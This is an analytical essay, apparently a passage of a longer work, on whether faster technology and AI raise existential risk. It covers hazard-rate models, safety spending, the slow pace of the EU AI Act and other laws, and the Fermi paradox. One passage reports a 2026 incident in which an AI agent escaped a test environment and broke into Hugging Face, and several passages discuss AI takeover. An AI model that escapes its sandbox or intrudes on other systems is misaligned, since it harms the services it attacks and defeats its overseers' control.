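Thorstad first objected that the time of perils hypothesis lacks a strong defence in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In *Summary*, a digest of a later version of the paper, Harris (2023) reports that Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but finds it unconvincing. In the 2020 model, consumption causes the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials,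 whether or not they consume more.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model withstands this criticism. The model puts technology directly into the hazard rate, but it also assumes that a large enough sacrifice of consumption can make any technology as safe as the planner likes. Once a method for making a dangerous pathogen is public, consuming less does not make it secret again. Vaccines and monitoring might contain the danger, and whether β is larger than α depends on whether they could do so at an affordable cost.

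Thorstad also doubts this. More work on safety may not be enough, and some of it may create new dangers. Harris gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. People would probably also use it for mining and military operations, which could make an impact more likely.

Another weakness of the 2020 model is that its exponents never change. Advanced AI might make safety work far more effective, or a new weapon might make it far less effective. A society that measured the exponents today could conclude that catastrophe was inevitable shortly before safety became much easier to achieve. The equation also leaves out people's ability to switch to safer products without consuming less. How the hazard rate changes may depend mostly on which technologies arrive first and how well particular institutions work, which no pair of constants can capture.

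Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer part of this with a more general model in which the exponents can vary. They find that, under optimal policy, acceleration raises the chance of survival whenever survival is possible. But they still assume that restraint affects the hazard rate at least as strongly as technology does, and even this does not guarantee survival. If the hazard rate is A·x, for instance, long-run survival is impossible at any exponential rate of technology growth. The general model makes the result less dependent on a particular equation, but there is still no measurement of how the hazard rate actually depends on technology and restraint.

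### Do governments behave like the planner?

Actual spending on safety seems to fall well short of the optimum. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that decade at about 1.85 percent, and judge that the measures would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points.

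That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. It is worth $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and delayed benefits are heavily discounted. Shulman and Thornley think that 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main value for a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. They conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending", even if future generations count for nothing. The size of the reduction is their own judgement, but even if it were several times too high, the benefits would still exceed the cost under the more favourable assumptions.

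Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same estimate to check that safety spending has diminishing returns. The $400 billion is about 0.064 percent of what the world will consume over the decade, and it would reduce the risk by at least 5.4 percent. This implies a β of at least 87 at present, compared with 2 in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the estimate as a figure for existential catastrophe, although it also covers disasters from which humanity could recover. With β set to 87 and the other values unchanged, their formula for the best policy implies that the planner should already be giving up about 3 percent of consumption. In the simulation, the planner gives up nothing for another 25 years. Either safety is much cheaper than the simulation assumes and governments are missing a chance to reduce risk at low cost, or the estimate for the first $400 billion is a poor guide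 to the effect of larger sums, or both.

Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly one dollar in every 700,000 that people consumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it omits both what people lose through regulation and spending that also protects against smaller disasters.

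Carl Shulman has also objected more directly to the idea of a planner, in a comment quoted in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, yet governments have built thousands of them. A country that fears conquest may keep paying for dangerous technology however rich it becomes. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh likewise expects governments and markets to underinvest in safety, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born.

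Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. They argue that a slowdown would reduce cumulative risk only if the policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. In their model, how severe it must be depends on the kind of failure.

Suppose that, after the peak, people always consume 10 percent more than the planner would allow. The hazard rate is then about 21 percent higher than it should be, but it still falls over time. Long-run survival drops from 65 to about 60 percent, and faster growth still helps.

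A slow response is much worse. With the simulation's values, technology raises the hazard rate by 2 percent a year, so x has to fall by more than 1 percent a year to bring the hazard rate down. The planner cuts x by 1.2 percent a year in the long run. If a society cut it by only 0.9 percent, the hazard rate would rise forever. If politics fixed that pace regardless of growth, slowing technological growth from 2 to 1.7 percent a year would let the hazard rate fall and make long-run survival possible. The case for acceleration therefore depends less on whether governments spend the right amount today than on whether they tighten safety faster when technology moves faster.

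### A few years instead of a century

In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, riceissa asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI mostly think about the next 20 to 100. Alex HT replied that faster growth would compress the curve into less time, but conceded that the long-run benefits of a boom would not arrive if AI determined humanity's future within 50 to 100 years.

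Only extraordinary growth would make the hazard rate fall fast enough. With the simulation's values, the hazard rate eventually falls at one fifth of the rate at which technology grows. At 20 percent growth a year, ten times the usual rate, the hazard rate would take about 17 years to halve. For wealth to halve it during the 1.5-year takeoff that the AI Futures Project considers possible, the amount people could consume would have to multiply by about ten each year. Even with a β of 87, it would have to multiply by about two and a half each year.

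Dangerous capabilities may also arrive before the wealth does. If AI spread slowly through the economy, voters would not yet be richer and would have no new reason to pay for safety. Unlike the planner in the model, real governments may not foresee the danger. As *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, if developers lock in an AI's values before people recognise the risk, mitigation may never happen.

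But a government that recognised the risk would not need to wait for growth. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance over the decade, which is less than 0.002 percent of world consumption. The world can already afford that, so it is hard to blame a lack of wealth if the money isn't spent. Time may be scarcer than money. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could come soon, several years of differential technological development (working on protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones) could be quite valuable. Those years would be worth having even without economic growth.

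## Do laws and institutions fall further behind when AI speeds up?

Laws, inspection bodies and safety research take years to build, and a faster AI industry does not automatically make them arrive sooner. If AI speeds up and they do not, the world will reach each level of capability with less protection in place. This worry depends on acceleration speeding up capability but not protection. The common claim that technology outruns institutions is too broad to support it, because institutions have always trailed technology and would fall no further behind if both sped up together.

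### Two clocks

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this in their 2024 paper, as a warning about the limits of their own argument for speed. The hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a factor x that stands for everything that makes technology less dangerous:

δ = A · x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

In this model, protection improves over time regardless of how technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5) and adds up to 2 over all time, which leaves a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5), so its total is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The same contrast holds for any two growth exponents when one is below 1 and the other is above it.

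Hurrying fails here because x has less time to fall before technology advances. In the slow world, technology reaches four times its starting level at t = 15, when x has fallen to 1/256. The fast world gets there at about t = 1.5, when x is still about 1/6, so its hazard rate at that level is 40 times as high. It passes through the level only about 19 times as quickly, so the risk from that stretch of progress is roughly double. Until technology reaches about 2.3 times its starting level, however, the fast world takes less risk from each step, because it hasn't yet given up much protection.

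People in the fast world might not notice that anything was wrong, because the hazard rate falls there too. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year in both worlds and one unit of time is ten years. In the slow world, the yearly hazards add up to 0.20 over the whole future. The fast world reaches that total after 30 years, even though its yearly hazard has halved by then. After 1,000 years its total is about 1.8.

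Protection doesn't have to speed up as much as technology does. If faster technology also made protection improve as (1 + t)^(−3), the total would be 2 again, even though the exponent for technology would have tripled and the exponent for protection would have risen by only 50%. So for AI, a lot depends on how much the acceleration also speeds up protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, who adjusts safety policy immediately, is the opposite extreme, and actual governments are somewhere in between.

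A regulator can also fall further behind without slowing down. If rules always arrive three years after the capability they address, and capability then starts improving 1.9 times as fast (METR's estimate for Anthropic's models), those three years contain as much progress as 5.7 years did before. To keep the gap from growing, the regulator would have to cut its delay to about 19 months.

### The urn of inventions

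Danger changes smoothly in the example, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a single discovery that could raise it suddenly. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

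The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Banning glass or metal would have been nearly impossible, so anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

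Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and while many pursue money or power, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

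Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Faster technological progress does not increase the number of civilization-destroying technologies that could be discovered. If the world would eventually discover them all anyway, speed only changes when that happens, unless the world is getting better at handling them. Bostrom's general remedies are policing that can intercept almost any preparation for mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. In some cases these would have to exist before the discovery. Bostrom estimates that monitoring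 everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. The money could probably be found, but agreement between states and safeguards against abuse would take much longer, if they are possible at all. Bostrom mentions very serious potential downsides but mostly sets them aside. An assessment of existential risk has to include them, because a world government that used such a system to entrench itself forever might also be an existential catastrophe.

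### Changing the order of arrival

A less drastic response is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up the ones that protect against them. This can help even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, because it can still change which technologies come first. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues have since developed the idea, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration.

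A hypothetical case shows how this differs from speeding up or slowing down all technology. A tool for designing pathogens will arrive in six years and a system for stopping any outbreak in ten, and the risk in between is 1 percent a year, or about 4 percent in total. If all technology moves twice as fast, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 2 percent. If only the design tool moves twice as fast, it arrives in year three, so the gap grows to seven years and the risk to about 7 percent. Delaying the tool by four years instead would close the gap.

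Bostrom's examples are fairly easy to classify as dangerous or protective. Laser isotope separation would make bomb material easier to produce, so researchers should leave it alone, while better monitoring of disease outbreaks is mostly protective. General-purpose AI is harder to classify, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Bostrom admits that the principle makes no sense if nobody can predict at all whether a technology will be dangerous. Where attack has a permanent advantage over defence, the principle can at best delay the harm.

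Slow institutions can also hold back protective technologies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects a flood of AI-designed candidates to overwhelm it. He therefore wants tighter rules for AI itself and faster approval for medicines, partly because faster approval may help defend against biological attacks. Using AI to design a vaccine in a week would do little to shorten the dangerous gap if approval then took years.

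### How long the laws took

Legal scholars call regulators' difficulty in keeping up with technology the pacing problem, a term unrelated to proposals to "pace" AI by limiting its progress. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes regulatory bodies built for slower change and adds that uncertainty about AI makes delay tempting. The European Union's AI Act is probably the best case to study because it is binding, covers the most advanced models and has a complete set of dates.

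| Date | The AI Act | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | Two years earlier, the best language models were barely coherent |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents member states, agrees its position | GPT-3.5 has just come out |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on the law | Early that year, the best models did little better than guessing on hard science questions |
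| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | By March, the best models outscored PhD-level experts on such questions |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those providers | AI writes most of the code at major AI companies |

The first two legal dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives the date of the agreement and the date the Act took effect, August 1, 2024. Getting from a proposal to powers over frontier AI companies took five years and three months. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these powers let the Commission demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

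Negotiation took about 32 of the 63 months, and final drafting, votes and publication took about eight. The other two years were phase-in time that the legislators chose to allow. During the second of those years, the European Commission explains, providers of the most advanced models already had to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. The legislators could have cut much of the phase-in without drafting or debating faster.

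The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI will take effect even later. They were due to apply from August 2026, but companies and member states objected that the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cited reports that the work would run into 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, then postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

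The Omnibus passed quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the legislators agreed on it in May 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*. So the EU can change its AI law in about eight months when governments and industry both want the change, though this time they mostly wanted more time. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, so the EU can add restrictions this quickly as well as delay them.

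Legal powers also need people to use them. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 38 according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their national point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline had been August 2025.

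American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits don't begin until 2028.

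The quickest measure is a voluntary one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, four months after the signing.

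AI sped up over the same months. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much more steeply in February 2026, while the EU was negotiating the Omnibus. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, it will come before the first Illinois audit and possibly before the EU's high-risk rules. If Toby Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI is closer to the truth, there is time to pass another law as slowly as the AI Act, and even to make a second attempt if the first goes badly.

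### A century in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect laws and institutions to fall much further behind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that the research effort AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow so quickly that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

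"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. About 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

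If thinking, voting and negotiating sped up tenfold along with technology, the same history would take less time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first result applies to this balanced acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unrealistic, because people's brains and the schedules of parliaments and courts would stay much as they are. They suggest imagining instead that technology moved at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

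They conclude that faster progress would bring distinctive problems that people should prepare for now, not that it would be worse overall. They think some preparations, such as agreements to share power once very capable AI exists, have to come before the acceleration. This makes the years before takeoff more important. A country that had already decided who may order an AI system to be shut down would not have to decide it in 20 minutes.

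Amodei, writing from inside the industry, similarly warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He worries that even policymakers' recent moves are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to have the power to block any model that fails. Until recently, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, because it was hard to know which risks a stricter law should target.

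Amodei proposes making laws and institutions move faster. This would suit a company that wants to keep building AI, so we should check how much faster they can move. If Congress passed his testing law in 12 months and the testing body took another year to hire staff and write its methods, the process would take two years, which is quick by the standards of the AI Act. The AI Futures Project considers an 18-month takeoff possible. If drafting began only when such a takeoff did, the law would come too late.

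### Does capability matter before anyone uses it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the speed of AI research matters so much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, and that people and organisations take decades to change their habits. Electricity brought little visible productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories had to be redesigned around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

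On this view, dangerous uses should spread even more slowly because mistakes do more harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing. In practice it missed two thirds of cases, partly because its developers had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics in the data it learned from. Failures like this make buyers and regulators cautious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities develop and should concentrate on how AI is deployed, where they have many chances to intervene.

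This is a good argument about hospitals, banks and courts, and it weakens the claim that institutions have only as long to adapt as it takes to train the next model. It is less convincing for existential dangers. AI companies are among the quickest to adopt their own products. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI speeds up AI research, the feedback loop runs inside a few firms and doesn't depend on outside customers adopting AI.

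An incident in July 2026 also makes it harder to separate development from deployment. An agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) calls it the first reported case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it happened without any customer having to adopt the technology.

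Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. For deliberate misuse, their case therefore rests on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. With biological weapons, for example, AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make all of these harder to get, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

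But resilience also depends on adoption. Schools, hospitals and power companies have to find money, train staff and replace old systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect all of this to be slow. Their account of diffusion and their concession about attackers together imply a version of the two-clock model in which attack runs on the fast clock and defence on the slow one.

### Could AI speed up the slow clock?

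In some fields AI already helps defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders eventually gained more than attackers because they could run the tools with full access to their own code. The transition was rough, though, and at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They estimate that restricting access to the best models would give defenders only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind. That would be enough time for a large software company to patch its products, but probably not for every small hospital.

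MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for something similar in government, with people building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and decision advice before takeoff, and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep officials from using advanced AI. The history of the AI Act suggests that such tools would help most with technical standards. These are long, detailed documents, and their lateness delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months or more, so faster drafting and checking might have saved a good deal of time. It is less clear that AI could have shortened the 32 months of negotiation, because governments and members of parliament had to decide what they were willing to accept, and setting out the options faster doesn't make politicians willing to choose one.

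Kapoor and Narayanan are not optimistic about the United States either. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they say that decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have weakened the government's ability to provide them. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. The White House accord has since produced action on auditing, but through voluntary agreement, so it doesn't show that Congress has become faster.

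A crisis can change what is politically possible. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Amodei thinks AI has reached a similar moment, and that policymakers are unusually willing to act because the evidence of danger is now clear.

Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident supports this only in part. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 29, less than a month after gaining its powers, and some of them covered safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But it could act that quickly because legislators had fixed the start date two years earlier. If the incident had happened in 2023, Europe would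 have had no such powers. Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Learning from crises also requires the first serious one to be small enough to survive and early enough to act on. Faster AI progress makes the second condition harder to meet. If dangerous capabilities emerge over ten years, a warning in the third year leaves seven years to respond. If they emerge over 18 months, a warning at the same point in the process leaves just over 12 months, and the institutions that have to respond may still be hiring the staff they need.

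### What would settle the question?

Supporters and critics of faster AI could test the two-clock premise by recording, for each new danger, when somebody first demonstrated it, how long a working countermeasure took to come into wide use, and how much AI improved in the meantime. If countermeasures arrived twice as fast when AI improved twice as fast, the gap would not be growing. The dates so far suggest that it is growing for binding law. The fastest steps were a postponement, a set of voluntary promises and the use of powers that took five years to create. This evidence is limited to a handful of cases, and none involves a government that believed it faced an emergency.

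It would also help to know how often serious incidents begin inside AI companies before a product goes on sale. If they are rare, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most of the protection can wait until deployment. They plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for agents that cross important capability thresholds, though they caution that crossing a threshold may not be enough to cause large real-world effects.

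New reporting rules should provide better data. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. These reports could show when each problem came to light, which is half of the measurement. Until now, governments have mostly had to learn those dates from the companies' own announcements.

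## Does the silence of the universe show that fast technology destroys civilisations?

Everything we know about how institutions cope with fast technology comes from one planet. The fate of other technological civilisations would be much better evidence, and some astronomers and philosophers think we already have a little of it. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, many with planets billions of years older than Earth, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilisation. Perhaps civilisations destroy themselves soon after they develop powerful technology.

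### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave this puzzle its best-known form in *The Great Filter* (1998), which describes a chain of steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The steps are a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage and, finally, expansion across the galaxy and beyond. Since nobody seems to have completed the chain, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

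If the origin of life was the improbable step, humanity has already passed it. If the improbable step is the last one, almost every civilisation like ours fails to take it, and ours probably will too. A civilisation could fail by going extinct, but also by permanently banning space settlement or because travel between stars is impossible.

Hanson thinks most of the filter lies in biology, and suggests 11 steps that might make it up: finding the right kind of star and planet, nine hard steps in evolution, and avoiding self-destruction. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in a review also called *The Great Filter*, calculate that if each step has a 1 percent chance of success, a given star has a 10⁻²² chance of producing a civilisation that spreads, so we would expect about one in the observable universe. In this example, humanity has passed ten of the 11 steps but still has only a 1 percent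 chance of passing the last. So if most of the filter is behind us, our outlook could still be either good or terrible.

Earth's history doesn't easily reveal which steps were hard. Life may be hard to start even though it appeared within a few hundred million years of the planet cooling. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar almost always fails. When the burglar does succeed, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes on average. Similarly, anyone who can study the history of life must live on a planet where every step happened in time, however hard it was.

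### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that space probes find Mars lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in the same solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, and the filter would have to come after the origin of life.

Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 30 percent chance that it lies between simple life and technology, and a 20 percent chance that it lies ahead of us. A probe then finds microbes on Mars that arose independently. Assume this discovery would be almost impossible in the first case and equally likely in the other two. The first case is now nearly ruled out, and the other two rise to about 60 and 40 percent. The chance that the filter lies ahead has doubled, although we have learned nothing new about AI or nuclear weapons.

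Fossils of complex animals would be worse news. If finding them also cut the 30 percent to 3 percent, the chance of a filter ahead would rise to 87 percent. Microbes that had travelled between Earth and Mars on rocks would be much weaker evidence, because life might still have started only once.

Bostrom adds that a filter ahead of us has to stop virtually every civilisation. He estimates that self-replicating probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could settle the whole galaxy in about 20 million years, so one surviving civilisation would be enough to end the silence. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. Bostrom later compared such a technology to a black ball drawn from an urn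 of possible inventions.

### Could AI be the filter?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that AI is the technology that destroys civilisations. He argues that AI progresses much faster than space travel because it depends mainly on data and computing power. Superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. Until a civilisation has such a settlement, a single catastrophe could destroy all of it. Garrett expects the same gap in all technical civilisations and concludes that they typically last 100 to 200 years.

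This lifetime goes into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending radio signals at a given time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilisation, L.

| Part of the equation | Value Garrett uses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Star formation rate × fraction of stars with planets × suitable planets per system | 0.1 a year | Astronomical observations |
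| Fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology | 0.1 | An optimistic assumption |
| Lifetime, L | 100 to 200 years | The AI scenario |
| Civilisations in the galaxy now | 1 to 2 | The product |

The result is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but almost any other result would be too. If the galaxy has 300 billion stars, a million of them have civilisations, and astronomers have examined 1,000 stars, the chance that the examined stars include one with a civilisation is only about 0.3 percent. With the other values in the table unchanged, a million civilisations corresponds to a civilisation lifetime of 100 million years. Radio searches therefore can't distinguish Garrett's figure from a lifetime about a million times longer.

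The biological assumption matters just as much. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If the right value is one in a million, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is only 0.1 even if they last a million years, and AI is not needed to explain the silence.

A year later, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, used nearly the same arithmetic to reach a more cheerful conclusion. He replaces a civilisation's lifetime with the period during which we could detect its technology. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, between becoming detectable from other stars and becoming obsolete. This takes about 2,000 years if technology doubles every 100 years, about 500 if it doubles every 25, and only 100 if it doubles every five. A period of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations,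 but the others may be alive and using technology we don't know how to look for. In both papers, fast progress makes civilisations disappear from view, and radio searches cannot show whether they have died.

### Would an AI that killed its makers stay quiet?

An AI able to destroy its makers might also be able to build Bostrom's probes. Garrett concedes in a 2024 paper that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. AI can therefore explain the silence only if it is usually destroyed along with its makers, stays at home or hides. Garrett describes one way both could be destroyed, in a global nuclear war caused by AI weapons and rapid automated decisions.

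Wilman and colleagues accept that superintelligence may threaten humanity within a few centuries, but they call the implications for the silence "less clear-cut" because whether such an AI would also threaten itself is more speculative. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar objection, that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least some probes or archives. The paper's answer is that such expansion may be quiet enough for us to have missed it.

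Losing control to a superintelligent AI, the danger behind much of the debate about AI speed, is a rather poor candidate for the Great Filter. If it had happened to many civilisations in our galaxy, and their AIs usually expanded visibly, we would expect to see the results. The silence is mild evidence against that combination, but it could still happen to us.

### Alone, or early

The universe may be silent because no other civilisations arose, rather than because technology destroyed them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the silence seems paradoxical only because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation. Its toy example has nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average, 0.1, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars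 should have about 100 civilisations and is almost certain to have at least one. But if we draw the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

The real factors are far more uncertain, especially how often life begins. Before accounting for the silence, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, using ranges meant to reflect current science. Accounting for it raises the chance to between 53 percent, based on radio searches, and 99.6 percent, based on the absence of any interstellar settlement.

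The silence mostly changes their estimate of how common life is. It lowers their median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by at most about half. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct. This would change if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would rule out many of the lowest estimates of how common life is, so Bostrom can be right to dread that discovery even if the silence alone is no cause for alarm.

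Another possibility is that other civilisations spread but haven't reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hard steps in evolution. If there are six, the chance of completing them all grows with the sixth power of time, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, around small stars that outlive the Sun, which makes humanity seem surprisingly early.

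Their explanation is that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. By their estimate, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of it. We don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so they arrive soon after their light does and already control most of the places from which they could be seen. If our descendants expand too, they might meet a loud civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

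In this model some civilisations spread, so the silence doesn't require a filter that stops all of them. Humanity's chances depend on how many quiet civilisations there are for each loud one. Hanson and colleagues calculate that the ratio of quiet to loud must exceed 10,000 to 1 before we should expect one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy. Finding the ruins of one would therefore suggest that civilisations like ours hardly ever spread.

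### Does our own existence point to a late filter?

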